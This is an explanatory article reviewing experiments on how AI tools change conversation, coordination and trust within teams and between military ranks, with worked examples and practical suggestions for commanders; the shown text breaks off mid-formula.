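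Workers with access to the AI tool spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, from an average of 11.7. Those who used the tool in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours, or 31% less. They replied to about as many email threads as before, and about as quickly. Time in meetings did not change significantly.

| Measure, per week | Average before the trial | Change with access | Range consistent with the data (95%) |
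|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −1.66 to −0.92 |
| Email threads replied to | 13.56 | −0.10 | −0.33 to +0.14 |
| Hours in video meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 | −0.01 to +0.17 |

Based on ranges calculated from the published standard errors, access to the tool is unlikely to have cut replies by more than about 2.5%, or meeting time by more than a minute a week. These null results are therefore evidence against a large fall in conversation by email or video, but the trial could not detect a fall in chats at someone's desk.

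People may be communicating differently even though the number of replies held steady. Copilot can summarise a thread and draft a reply, so two colleagues could exchange the same number of emails while each reads and writes less. The researchers saw how long people spent and what they opened, but not the content. Documents with several contributors took about 42 hours less to complete, down from an average of 288 hours, while documents with a single author took as long as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers may have felt comfortable using AI to keep up with each other's edits. Some of the time saved could have come from colleagues spending less time explaining those edits to each other, but the data cannot show whether it did.

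Dillon and colleagues think that workers changed what they could change alone. Anyone can process an inbox differently, but shortening a weekly meeting requires everyone's agreement. The typical participant had only one close colleague with the tool. Even in the half of the sample whose colleagues had the most access, an average of only 37% of those colleagues had it. The trial is good evidence that giving a few people an AI assistant leaves a team's email and meetings largely unchanged. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when everyone on a staff has one, as is now the case in many workplaces.

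### When colleagues discuss the AI's advice

AI can also give people something to talk about. Todd Hall of the University of Kansas, with John Gardner and Zachary Wright of Brigham Young University, had teams of three run a simulated factory for ten rounds. One person managed operations, one quality and one demand, and they had to adjust as the plant's performance and customers' wants changed. The researchers wondered whether people given an AI tool would concentrate on it and ignore their teammates.

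Using AI can lead colleagues to talk to each other more, according to the University of Kansas' *Human-AI interactions stimulate coordination among co-workers and improve team performance, study finds* (February 2026). Some participants just typed in the AI's recommendation, but more often they used it to start a conversation with their teammates. Hall suggests that AI can also settle some of the details of an unfamiliar job, which leaves people more time to build relationships. The university's account gives neither the number of teams nor the size of the effects, so it doesn't show how much AI stimulates discussion.

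Hall also says the AI helped new teammates trust one another, because when the AI supports a colleague's claim, the claim has two opinions behind it. This is true only if the colleague reached the view independently. Otherwise the team counts one opinion twice, as Chiang's groups may have done. A team can therefore talk more about an AI's advice without questioning it more. A leader who hears lively agreement could ask who held the view before seeing the AI's recommendation.

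### What could reconcile the results

The studies placed the AI in quite different positions, which may explain much of the disagreement between them.

| Setting | What the AI did | Who saw its output | Did people need one another? | Talk between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-minute student chat | Spoke more than anyone | Everyone | For a joint decision, without separate roles | Less responsive |
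| Imagined office tasks | Helped one worker | That worker, or colleagues too | Asking a colleague was optional | Less intention to ask, mainly with private use |
| Advertising task | Chatted and edited as a partner | One person | There was no other person | Impossible by design |
| Six-month office trial | Summarised and drafted | Mostly the user | As usual in each job | Similar number of email replies and hours of meetings |
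| Factory simulation | Gave recommendations | Not stated in the university's account | Yes, with three separate roles | Recommendations prompted discussion |

When an AI joins a conversation, people have less time and attention for each other. In an 18-minute chat, each AI message gives a student more to read before replying to the other student. If the AI gives a recommendation and then stops, people are free to discuss it. This fits the contrast between the student chat and the factory, but those experiments also differed in the task, the people and the quality of the AI's contributions. The weekly student teams show that an AI can speak without taking most of the turns, but not whether this protects conversation between people.

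Making an AI's output visible may encourage conversation among colleagues who would otherwise use it privately, but may do little good when the AI already takes up much of the conversation. In the office scenarios, people were more willing to ask for help when they shared the AI, because colleagues could see what the problem was. But students in the group chat responded less to one another even though everyone could see every message the AI sent.

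People also have more to discuss when none of them can finish the job alone. The factory's operations manager could get a recommendation from the AI but still needed to know what the quality and demand managers would do. A worker polishing a presentation, by contrast, could stop once the AI's answer looked good enough. This explanation also fits the better intensive care teams that Bienefeld and colleagues observed, in which doctors and nurses had different jobs.

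These explanations came after the results, and no experiment here varied all three conditions. A direct test would keep the number of people the same and vary whether the AI speaks or only advises, whether one member or all members see its output, and whether each person holds information the others need. That makes eight combinations. Researchers would count questions and objections between people separately from messages to the AI, because a single total can be misleading, as with Ju and Aral's 56%.

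In the meantime, a brigade could set its drafting tool to stay out of the staff's group chat unless someone asks it a question. When an AI output affects other sections, officers could post it where those sections can see it, with a one-line question instead of the whole exchange. For plans and important drafts, where the office scenarios suggest people are most likely to stop consulting colleagues, the commander could ask, "Who else has looked at this?" This takes a few seconds and prompts the captain to consult someone else without implying that the captain or the AI made a mistake. Officers should not have to share every trial prompt, because if they think the commander reads them all, they may take their awkward questions to a private tool.

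## Coordinating a team whose members talk less

When officers ask an AI questions instead of asking each other, they lose whatever else those conversations did besides provide answers. Some of those effects may not be worth keeping. To decide, a leader needs to know how conversation helps people coordinate and whether teams that talk less perform worse. The experiments on this studied peers, or individuals with a single partner. None had a leader question an AI's output, so the advice to leaders below is inferred from other settings.

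### What conversation does for coordination

Common ground is what people in a group know and know that the others know. Two officers may each have read that a road is flooded, but the flood is not common ground until each has a sign that the other has read it. When they talk, they get such signs constantly, from a nod, a question or a repeated word. They also settle on names for things, which saves effort later. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) connects this shared language with shared mental models, which are matching ideas of what is happening, why, and what will probably happen next.

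People also learn who knows what by talking to each other. Psychologists call a team's system for keeping track of this "transactive memory." For example, an officer who has heard the engineer answer questions about bridges knows to ask the engineer the next time one comes up.

Conversation lets people pass on information before anyone asks for it. To do this, they have to know what their colleagues are working on, which they often find out by overhearing them. Conversation also exposes misunderstandings, because a reply that doesn't fit shows the speaker that the listener has understood something else.

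### A handover in which every fact is right

Suppose a patient is recovering from abdominal surgery with an epidural catheter, a thin tube beside the spine that delivers pain relief. The night doctor has paused the patient's blood thinner, because a dose given too close to the tube's removal can cause bleeding that presses on the spinal cord. At seven in the morning, an AI system summarizes the night's notes for the day doctor. According to the summary, the blood thinner is on hold and should restart in the morning, the pain team will remove the epidural at ten, and the patient's blood pressure was low overnight but is now stable.

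All of this is correct. The night doctor meant the blood thinner to restart after the tube was out, but the day doctor takes "in the morning" to mean the eight o'clock drug round and prescribes the blood thinner for then.

If the two doctors had talked, the day doctor might have said, "So she gets it at eight?" and the night doctor would have corrected the misunderstanding at once. A nurse nearby might have overheard "blood thinner" and mentioned, without being asked, that the epidural was still in. The day doctor would also have learned which anaesthetist had planned the timing and could answer questions about it, unlike from the summary, which lists only "pain team".

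The loss of common ground is harder to see. The nurse who gives the eight o'clock dose has read the same summary and noticed the line about the epidural. She assumes the doctor noticed it too and took it into account. Both have the facts, but neither knows how the other interpreted them.

A better summary would name the anaesthetist and put the two related lines together, and prescribing software might catch the conflict. Spoken handovers fail too, because a tired doctor may forget to mention the blood pressure. But whoever writes the summary, human or AI, cannot tell from the text alone how the reader has understood it. It is probably safest for both doctors to have the summary in front of them while they talk for two minutes.

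### Teams that talked less and scored lower

In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (January 2025), Qin, Lee and Sajda had teams of three steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed, and each saw only part of the scene. Ten teams consisted of three people new to the task. In twelve others, two newcomers flew with "Alice", which controlled the speed. The researchers introduced Alice as an advanced AI, but it was an experienced experimenter speaking through a voice changer.

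The teams with Alice passed significantly fewer rings. They also spoke less often and for less time. The two kinds of team did about equally well on the largest rings, but the gap appeared on the medium and small ones, which needed closer coordination.

Talking less cannot fully explain why the human-AI teams did worse, and may not have been a cause at all. The researchers had teams stay silent in some trials, use only command words such as "faster" and "left" in others, and speak freely in the rest. The all-human teams were clearly ahead even in the silent trials, and within each kind of team, scores hardly differed between silence and free speech.

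Talking can still be useful. The rule changed every five trials, so a team could work something out aloud and then use it without talking a few minutes later. Steering through rings, unlike planning a march, also leaves little time for discussion and little to discuss.

Several other things could explain the gap. People flying with Alice pressed their controls more often, which Qin and colleagues interpret as an attempt to compensate for a partner they thought inadequate. Overcorrecting would make the craft harder for everyone to steer. The researchers also ran the two kinds of team in separate phases, so the participants may have differed in other ways. The gap could also come from what people believed about Alice or from the consistent manner that the experimenter had to keep up, but not from the limits of real software, because a human expert was flying as Alice.

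Participants' trust in Alice rose over the three sessions, while the performance gap, which was not significant in the first session, became clear in the second and third. A leader who asked these teams whether they were getting used to their AI would have heard encouraging answers that told them nothing about the teams' performance.

### An escape room with uneven results

In *Teaming Up with Artificial Agents in Non-routine Analytical Tasks*, Cominelli, Galatolo and colleagues (2026) gave teams of students 25 minutes to solve four puzzles and get out of a room. Twenty teams had three humans. Another 57 had two humans and an artificial agent running on ChatGPT-4. The agent was a plain computer box, an on-screen avatar or a lifelike humanoid robot.

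| Measure | Three humans | Two humans and an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped in time | 85% | 67% |
| Average time on the first puzzle | 400 seconds | 249 seconds |
| Average total time of teams that escaped | 1,161 seconds | 980 seconds |
| Average errors per completed puzzle | 7.30 | 3.78 |

Some teams with an agent were very fast and others never escaped, while the all-human teams were slower and more consistent. Only the time saved on the first puzzle, which involved anagrams, remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They call the study exploratory and say the difference in escape rates is not statistically robust. The lower error rate also needs caution because it leaves out four of the teams with an agent. On the first puzzle, which every team attempted, teams with an agent made slightly more errors than all-human teams (8.91 against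 7.85).

Cominelli and colleagues suggest that results varied so much because some teams integrated the agent better than others. That may be right, but the comparison cannot show whether conversation made the difference. They chose not to closely compare how all-human teams and teams with an agent talked, because people discussed the puzzles freely with each other but exchanged questions and answers with the agent. The teams with an agent also had one fewer person to notice clues.

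For a leader, how much results vary between teams matters as much as the average. If a brigade gives the same tool to six staffs, the success of the best one is poor evidence of how well the other five will do.

### Earlier experiments with drone crews and a video game

Researchers found weaker communication in teams with an artificial member well before language models became common. In a simulator based on the ground station of the US Air Force's Predator drone, a navigator, a pilot and a photographer had to exchange information to take good pictures of targets. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) summarises an experiment in which a computer model of human thinking acted as the pilot. Crews with this model performed as well as all-human crews, although their communication and coordination were weaker.

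In the 2019 study, 22 pairs of people went through ten missions with an experimenter who imitated the synthetic pilot and its limited vocabulary. The researchers added faults, such as the pilot misunderstanding a message. Trust in the pilot fell over time in crews at every level of performance, and was lowest in the worst-performing crews. Low- and medium-performing crews also trusted their human teammates less. Distrust may have made these crews perform badly, but repeatedly missing targets may also have made them trust everyone around them less, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

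Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) provide stronger causal evidence in *Super Mario Meets AI* because they assigned automated teammates at random. According to Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024), 110 two-person teams played twelve rounds of a video game in which they gathered ingredients for a recipe. After six rounds, an AI replaced one member of some teams. Over the last six, these teams gathered three fewer ingredients on average than teams that stayed together.

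The AI played the game better than people did, but replacing a teammate with it lowered the team's performance and increased coordination failures. The effects were largest in the short term and in teams of low or medium skill. The replacement caused the decline, but part of the decline may have come from losing a practised partner, which could also have happened with a new human teammate. The experiment does not isolate the effect of talking less.

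Teams of humans and AI sometimes outperform all-human teams. They did in *Who/What Is My Teammate?* (2021), where teams made up only of AIs scored highest. Although the mixed teams outscored the all-human teams, their sense of thinking alike was 58% lower.

### Whether losing the discussion causes the harm

These experiments show that adding an artificial teammate can reduce communication and can reduce performance, but they do not show that less communication causes worse performance. To test that, researchers would have to vary only how much the people may say to each other, and keep the AI and the number of people the same. Qin's team came closest to this and found almost no effect, but in a task that needed little discussion.

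*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, is relevant to tasks that need more discussion. In two laboratory experiments, teams made predictions and received an algorithm's advice early, late or not at all. Teams that got the advice early adopted it more readily and made better decisions, but they put less effort into working out together how the predictors related to the outcome. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made teams perform worse.

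So a team can skip the discussion and do well as long as the advice is good. Part of the value of discussion is protection against bad advice, so it matters most when the algorithm is wrong. Early advice also made teams rely on the algorithm more, so the experiments do not show how much of the harm from poor advice came from the missing discussion. They do give leaders a reason to let staff talk through a new kind of problem before showing them the AI's answer. Leaders have less reason to do this for a familiar task with a well-tested tool.

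### How an AI directs what people talk about

An AI can influence a team's conversation even when nobody thinks of it as a teammate. In one of two experiments, Riedl and colleagues had 20 teams of three or four people work out the hidden rules of a treasure puzzle during a 40-minute video call. At fixed intervals, the teams heard a recorded message from an AI "Puzzle Master". Its hints were useful for half the teams and useless or misleading for the rest, and its voice sounded either human or robotic.

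Teams talked more about a part of the puzzle right after the AI mentioned it. They also became more likely to use the AI's words, for example switching from "diamonds" to "gems" after the AI said "gems". Overall, the share of mentions that used the AI's term rose by about 6 percentage points, and by 15 points when the AI was helpful and sounded human. Teams with an unhelpful AI largely ignored its names for the central parts of the puzzle but still adopted its words for minor ones.

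This happened even though 77% of participants did not regard the AI as part of the team and most did not trust it. The recordings could not respond to anything people said. Riedl and colleagues acknowledge that a printed sheet of instructions would probably have a similar effect, but they argue that people can check a sheet once, while a language model keeps producing new wording.

The other experiment tested whether people keep using such words afterwards. Ninety-seven people answered customer complaints with ChatGPT, which the researchers had set to write either warmly or formally. Each person then discussed the work face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. On average, each remark contained 3.00 words that the person's own version had used and 2.79 from the other version. The effect is small, about one extra word in every five remarks, but it appeared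 after people had stopped using ChatGPT.

The evidence about agreement and cohesion is weaker. Teams' ratings of their agreement on strategy differed between the versions of the Puzzle Master, but there were only five teams per version, and the published test statistic and p-value do not match. Teams with the unhelpful robotic voice were the most cohesive, judging by the pronouns they used. The researchers interpreted this as people uniting against an outsider. If so, staff who enjoy mocking their drafting tool may feel united without being any better at finding its errors.

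The effect on attention matters most for a leader. If an AI summary lists four risks, the staff will probably talk about those four. Because meeting time is limited, they may then neglect a fifth, but this is an inference, since the experiment measured what the AI added to the conversation, not what it displaced. A commander could ask the staff to list the risks themselves before anyone opens the summary, or ask afterwards what is missing from it.

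### Missing information and ambiguous information

Chen and Zhang's *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* (October 2025) compared two ways a message can mislead. An omission leaves out something the listener needs, while an ambiguous message, such as "This option still needs consideration," can mean several things. Each of the 126 participants planned and wrote a popular astronomy column with one partner, either an AI or a trained assistant posing as another participant. Every participant encountered one omission and one ambiguous message.

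Ambiguity was linked to worse communication and, less clearly, to worse performance. Communication suffered more with an AI partner. This makes sense, because people can ask about a gap they notice but may misread a vague sentence and carry on for some time without realising.

The result on trust is much weaker than the paper suggests. In the abstract, the researchers blame omissions by the AI for lowering trust, but in their analysis they attribute the larger fall to ambiguity. They also measured trust only once, after participants had received both kinds of message, so we can't tell from the ratings which kind harmed trust more.

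The finding that omissions are less harmful may not apply to AI summaries either. In the experiment, the partner might respond to only part of a plan the participant had just proposed, so the participant could see what was missing. Someone reading a summary of a meeting they did not attend has nothing to compare it with. An omission in a summary may therefore be harder to notice than an ambiguous phrase. A reader can ask the writer what an ambiguous phrase means, but to find an omission, someone has to check the source or talk to a person who was there.

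### When less talk is efficient

A team that talks less may still coordinate well, since good teams often say little. Surgeons and nurses who have worked together for years can complete an operation with few words, and a staff that has to discuss everything may be confused rather than careful. If everyone can see the fuel state in an AI summary, nobody needs to read it out.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies, concludes that human-AI teams benefit more from timely, structured communication suited to the situation than from more communication. People liked AI teammates that offered information and replied quickly, but did not want constant messages once the team had a routine. The conclusion is sensible but rests on limited evidence, because communication was the main subject of only eight studies and the review did not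 grade the quality of the studies it included.

The order in which team members send messages seems to matter especially. Zhou and Gorman (2024), in *The Impact of Communication Timing and Sequencing on Team Performance*, analysed messages from drone crews with and without an AI member. The two kinds of crew differed in when they sent messages, but it was the sequence of messages that predicted performance. In the drone task, the pilot needs the navigator's altitude and speed for a target before agreeing on them with the photographer. A message can arrive a little early or late without harm, as long as it comes before the step that depends on it. The finding is a correlation, so it may only reflect that better crews find it easier to keep to an order.

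Routines may work less well when conditions differ from those in which people learned them. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe a study of how engineering design teams responded to unexpected changes. Communication rose more sharply in teams with an AI than in all-human teams. Members of the teams with an AI rated their communication as poorer, but these teams did not necessarily perform worse. In simulated space missions with disrupted communication links, the more resilient teams reorganised themselves and recovered faster. Teams that talk less therefore need a way to start talking again when conditions change.

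The surgeons and nurses can be quiet because they have built up common ground. A team that has never talked much may sound the same to an outsider. A leader can tell the two apart by asking two team members separately what happens next and who would know if it went wrong. If their answers match, the team can probably talk less.

### Which exchanges to protect

No experiment covered here compared teams that kept particular conversations with teams that dropped them. The list below is therefore inferred from what conversation does and from the closest available evidence, which all comes from peers, pairs or individuals.

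| Exchange to protect | What it adds to an accurate summary | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's statement of intent | The purpose of the plan, with a chance to ask about it | Explicitly shared goals especially helped mixed teams in *Let's Think Together!*, a simulated emergency response |
| Repeating the plan back in one's own words | A sign of what the listener has understood | Ambiguity harmed communication between partners |
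| Handover between shifts | Doubts, unfinished business and the names of people to ask | The order of messages predicted drone crews' performance |
| Dissent | Attention to what the AI left out | Teams talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned |
| Debrief | A shared account of what the AI and the people got right and wrong | People keep misjudging AI teammates, according to research that Kargarnovin and colleagues review |

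The leader should state the intent in person, without reading from an AI draft. Staff can then ask which goal comes first if the plan starts to fail, and hear one another's questions.

People should repeat a plan in their own words because it is easy to copy the AI's wording. A captain who says "secure the crossing to enable onward movement" may only be repeating the draft. Saying "we hold the bridge until the fuel trucks are over, even if we're late" shows what the captain thinks the order means, so the commander can correct it. A reply written by an AI would not show the commander how the captain understands the order.

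Repeating every instruction back would waste time. Suppose people misunderstand 5% of instructions, and repeating an instruction back catches 80% of these misunderstandings but takes two people one minute each. By the checking rule, ignoring false alarms, this is worthwhile when a misunderstanding would waste more than 2 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 50 minutes of work. These numbers are invented, but it is probably worth repeating back a march order and not a room booking request.

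At the end of a handover, the person leaving could say what worries them most and who knows more about it. A summary of events can easily leave out both, since the worry may not be in the notes. The leader also needs to set aside a specific time in the meeting for dissent, after the staff have heard the plan and before anyone acts on it.

A debrief should start from a record of what the AI produced and what happened. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe a study in which people overestimated AI teammates and assumed that an AI good at one kind of problem would be good at others. Repeated feedback did not fully correct this. A list of the week's wrong march times would give people something to correct the mistake with, while exchanging impressions might only spread it.

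The team can probably drop other exchanges, such as reading out figures that everyone can see, asking a colleague for a fact that is one click away in a reliable source, and confirming receipt of routine messages when the software already shows it. If eight people spend twenty minutes giving status reports, that takes 160 minutes of working time. If each person reads a summary for three minutes instead, that takes 24. The team could then spend five minutes together on the leader's intent, and two people could talk for another five at the handover. This would add 50 minutes and still save 86 overall.

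Some status meetings help people notice problems as well as share information. When the logistics officer reads out the fuel figures, the operations officer may realise that a planned move is impossible. Before cancelling such a meeting, a leader could replace it for two weeks with the summary and ask each section, "Does anything here change what you're doing?" If problems that the meeting would have caught start turning up late, the leader can bring it back.

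## Keeping trust between ranks when reports and orders are made with AI

When a captain hands the commander a fuel estimate drafted with an AI tool, the commander has to judge both the estimate and the captain who checked it. If the commander then sends the battalions an order that follows an AI's recommendation, along with a thank-you note the AI wrote, the recipients have to judge whether the commander has thought about the order and means the thanks.

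Leaders and subordinates can lose trust in each other even when every figure is correct. Most of the evidence comes from people who read about an imagined leader, colleague or job applicant and rated them. Some comes from leaders who said what they would do. One field experiment involved paid work, but each participant worked alone with an AI. None of these studies had a leader question a subordinate about an AI output.

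### When a leader takes an AI's advice

People who dislike algorithms might also trust a leader less for listening to one. Taguchi, Tanaka and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Second-order trust in algorithms*, an experiment whose plan they registered before collecting data. They asked 1,011 US workers to imagine working for Alex, a production manager at an electronics company. An adviser proposed new products that the company could make without an overseas base. Alex considered the proposal overnight, then told the staff to follow it. Depending on the version, the adviser was either a man called Bob or software called B.O.B., and the business was either stable or disrupted by the COVID-19 pandemic.

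Taguchi and colleagues report that aversion to the algorithm spilled over to Alex, mainly by lowering affect-based trust, the sense that one can share problems with someone and get a caring response. Their tables give this little support. On a 7-point scale, affect-based trust in Alex was only 0.01 points lower when the adviser was software, and the data are consistent with anything from about 0.15 lower to 0.13 higher. Trust in Alex's competence and reliability was 0.06 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

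The reported spillover rests on an adjusted analysis in which the software's effect on trust seemed to depend on the business environment (p = 0.072, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). In that analysis, trust was 0.17 points higher with the software adviser in stable times and 0.05 points lower in the pandemic. The analysis adjusted for how much participants agreed with Alex's plan, which they rated after learning who had proposed it. If the software made people like the plan less, this adjustment removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

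The experiment is weak evidence about warmth between ranks, because participants had to say whether they had "a sharing relationship" with a man they had just read about. It is better evidence that a leader loses little trust by following software's advice, at least after taking time to consider it.

*Understanding the Nuances of How Followers Perceive AI Leadership* (Gordon, 2026) compared a human leader, an AI leader and a human leader supported by AI. In the first of two experiments, 281 students read a description of a marketing company and emails from their supposed supervisor. They trusted the human most (5.00 out of 7), the AI-supported human less (4.66) and the AI least (4.33). But the descriptions presented the human as caring about employees and the AI as focused on tasks, so the students may have reacted to a cold description rather than to AI.

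Gordon removed these descriptions in the second experiment, with 420 students, and trust in the three leaders no longer differed significantly. This suggests that the descriptions had affected trust. However, many participants could not identify which kind of leader they had read about, which would also have reduced any difference.

Explaining decisions had a much larger effect. In the second experiment, some leaders said that the next steps were based on market trends, customer data and team discussions, while others said only that the steps were set. Trust averaged 4.92 for leaders who explained and 3.32 for those who did not. The gain was about 1.9 points for human leaders, with or without AI support, and 1.0 for the AI leader. In the first experiment the average gain was 0.7, but the more open leaders there also responded to feedback and did what they had said they would, so the gain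 reflects more than explanation.

A commander who follows an AI's recommendation has good reason to explain the decision to the staff. "We're taking the northern route because the bridge on the southern one can't carry the fuel trucks" gives the staff a reason they can check and shows that the commander has adopted the decision as their own. "The model ranked this route first" only names the tool. A commander who cannot give a reason of the first kind probably needs to consider the decision further.

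### Messages that an AI writes or delivers

People seem to mind AI more when a leader uses it to express appreciation or concern. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,100 professionals about AI-assisted emails, according to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* (2025). They found that managers who used medium or high AI assistance for routine messages risked seeming less trustworthy, even though AI-assisted writing can look professional. Between 40% and 52% of employees thought supervisors were sincere when AI had done much of the writing, compared with 83% when it had helped only lightly, according to Asianet Newsable's *Study shows using AI in workplace emails can damage trust*.

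Using AI to write messages hurts readers' opinion of the sender more than their opinion of the text. The university's *Should you use AI to write work emails?* describes an earlier study of almost 900 professionals, in which Coman and Cardon found that people judged AI-generated business messages professional, effective and direct. Praise and congratulations are different because part of their value comes from the sender's effort. Similarly, Claessens, Veitch and Everett found that people were far less critical of using AI to write code or organise schedules than of using it for social tasks, according to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*.

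Leaders seem to expect this reaction. In one of four preregistered studies in *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2026), 599 supervisors were led to believe that they would run an online team. For each of six topics, they chose whether to ask team members for feedback themselves or have an AI assistant call to ask. They chose the AI 71% of the time for operational topics, such as deadlines, and 31% of the time for sensitive ones, such as bullying. The experiment ended before any calls took place, so it did not measure how a team would have responded.

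In another of the studies, 302 managers were willing to let an AI assistant handle 41% of their communication with subordinates, compared with 49% for a human assistant. They expected the AI to make them look less caring. Seeing a warm message from an AI can weaken this reluctance. Raveendhran and colleagues found that people who saw a caring AI-written reply to an overwhelmed employee were willing to use the AI 32% of the time, compared with 22% for people who saw a more distant reply. But Cardon and Coman's results suggest that kind wording may reassure the leader who sends it more than the employee who suspects an AI wrote it.

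A commander can reasonably let an AI send out the exercise timetable, but thanks, condolences and reprimands should come from the commander. Two plain sentences will probably build more trust than a polished page.

### What people lose by admitting that they used AI

Subordinates who say they used AI also risk losing trust. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report thirteen experiments in which participants had less trust in people who disclosed AI use than in those who did not. The participants rated supervisors, subordinates, professors and analysts, among others. Ober (2025) reports some of the drops in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and by 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it.

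Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a rule requiring everyone to disclose would not by itself prevent the loss of trust. Trust fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

A different research team, Reif, Larrick and Soll, found a similar penalty in four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people (*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, 2025). People who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and others did. An earlier poster on the project, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), reports that in a hiring task with real incentives, evaluators who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire AI users.

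Reviewers can penalize people for using AI even when the work is the same. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers rated identical computer code. Those who believed that an engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. A commander who marks down AI-assisted reports may therefore treat some officers worse than others for equally good work.

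Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, looked for the reasons. They asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 76 thought her conduct inappropriate in some way. They called it unusual, insincere or "taking the easy route", and some wondered who was really responsible for the hiring decision. In a further experiment and a replication, disclosing AI use made people seem less typical, less committed and less authentic, which lowered trust in them. The same two researchers ran the replication, so it adds less evidence than an independent one would.

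Nearly all of these judgements concern strangers, and a commander who has worked with a captain for two years has much better evidence of the captain's commitment. The penalty may also shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. *Inspired or entitled?*, a paper on how people respond to colleagues' AI-assisted performance, argues that knowing who uses AI is less informative once most people use it, and that colleagues also respond to the results of the work. This is plausible, but it does not contradict the earlier experiments, and nobody yet knows how quickly the penalty will fade.

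### Why people hide it

Hiding AI use is risky too. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people were trusted less when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. Disclosure is therefore safer for a captain who is sure to be found out, but many captains might never be found out.

Suppose a captain who discloses AI use loses 10 points of the commander's trust, and one who is caught hiding it loses 15. If nothing else is at stake, the captain does better by hiding it if the chance of being caught is below 10/15, or about 67%. Now suppose the commander questions only the reports that disclose AI use, and that the extra work and embarrassment are as bad for the captain as losing another 4 points. The captain then does better by hiding it if the chance of being caught is below 14/15, or about 93%.

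| Whom the commander questions | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding if discovery is 80% likely | Expected cost of hiding if discovery is 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those who disclose | 14 | 12 | 4.5 |
| Everyone | 14 | 16 | 8.5 |
| Everyone, in a unit where disclosure costs only 3 | 7 | 16 | 8.5 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why fair questioning helps and why it may not be enough. If the commander questions everyone, a captain can't avoid questions by hiding AI use. But a captain who is unlikely to be caught still gains by hiding it, unless the commander also reduces the penalty for admitting it. Some people will disclose AI use because they think it is right, regardless of the consequences, and a commander who questions only disclosed work makes things hardest for them.

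Students who disclosed AI use were more likely to face accusations than those who hid it, according to research by Vetter and colleagues (2025) summarised by the University of Economics – Varna. The students who disclosed may also have used AI more, so the comparison does not prove that disclosure caused the accusations. But a student who hears about it could easily conclude that disclosure brings trouble, and so could a lieutenant who watches the only officer to mention the drafting tool get twenty minutes of questions.

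Hidden AI use also makes checking worse, because a commander who doesn't know that AI wrote a paragraph may not look for the errors AI drafts tend to contain.

### Careless work and AI-assisted work

Leaders have a legitimate complaint about some AI-assisted work. An officer can now produce ten tidy pages in a few minutes and send them on without reading them. This might save the officer 40 minutes, but if six recipients each spend 15 minutes working out which parts they can use, they lose 90 minutes that the officer doesn't see.

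A long, well-organised report used to be a sign that someone had spent time on it, but it is now weak evidence of effort. Judging the report by whether its author used AI is a poor substitute. That test can penalise good work, as the identical code in the experiment by Acar and colleagues shows, and it would pass a careless report written entirely by hand.

A commander can better judge a report by its content and by what its author knows about it. The commander can pick one figure and ask how the captain got it, or compare a paragraph with its source. A captain who checked the report can usually answer quickly, or say which parts they did not check. If a captain repeatedly passes on errors that a short check would have caught, the commander should trust that captain's reports less. The commander should also find out whether the captain had time to check, because an officer with eight reports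 due by noon may have had to send them unchecked.

### When a question sounds like distrust

A captain may take "Did you use AI for this?" as an accusation, because it is about the captain's conduct and does little to establish whether the figure is right. The commander can instead ask about the figure itself, for example "Where does the 4,000 litres come from?" Even that question can feel like an accusation if the commander asks it of only one person, or only after a mistake. *Shame or Anger?*, a paper on how employees respond to criticism of their performance from leaders and from AI, describes shame as a feeling of inadequacy that makes people blame themselves and withdraw. A captain who hears the question as criticism may respond similarly, by volunteering less information.

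The closest direct evidence comes from a study of workers whose evaluator could see how much they relied on AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US freelancers to sort blurred pictures into categories such as bird, knife or truck. They chose an answer, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to it if it differed. A human resources specialist rated each worker, and the ratings affected who would get another job at double the pay. The specialist saw how accurate every worker was and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

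Workers whose reliance was visible switched less often (26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%) and were less accurate (76.4% instead of 79.1%). They did not become better at choosing when to switch. They under-relied on the AI even though Almog had told everyone that the specialist would judge them only on their likely accuracy in the same task with the same AI. Telling the workers that the specialist had been assured of their good records did not help.

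The workers' fear had some basis. Almog later had some of them rate one another. They were more likely to be paired with someone they had rated highly, and their pay depended on their partner's accuracy. On average, they marked each other down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer.

Almog's model of the workers' choice shows what such a penalty can do. Let κ be the chance that the AI is right and λ the penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers. A worker who wants the best rating should switch only if their confidence in their own answer is below

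κ − λ

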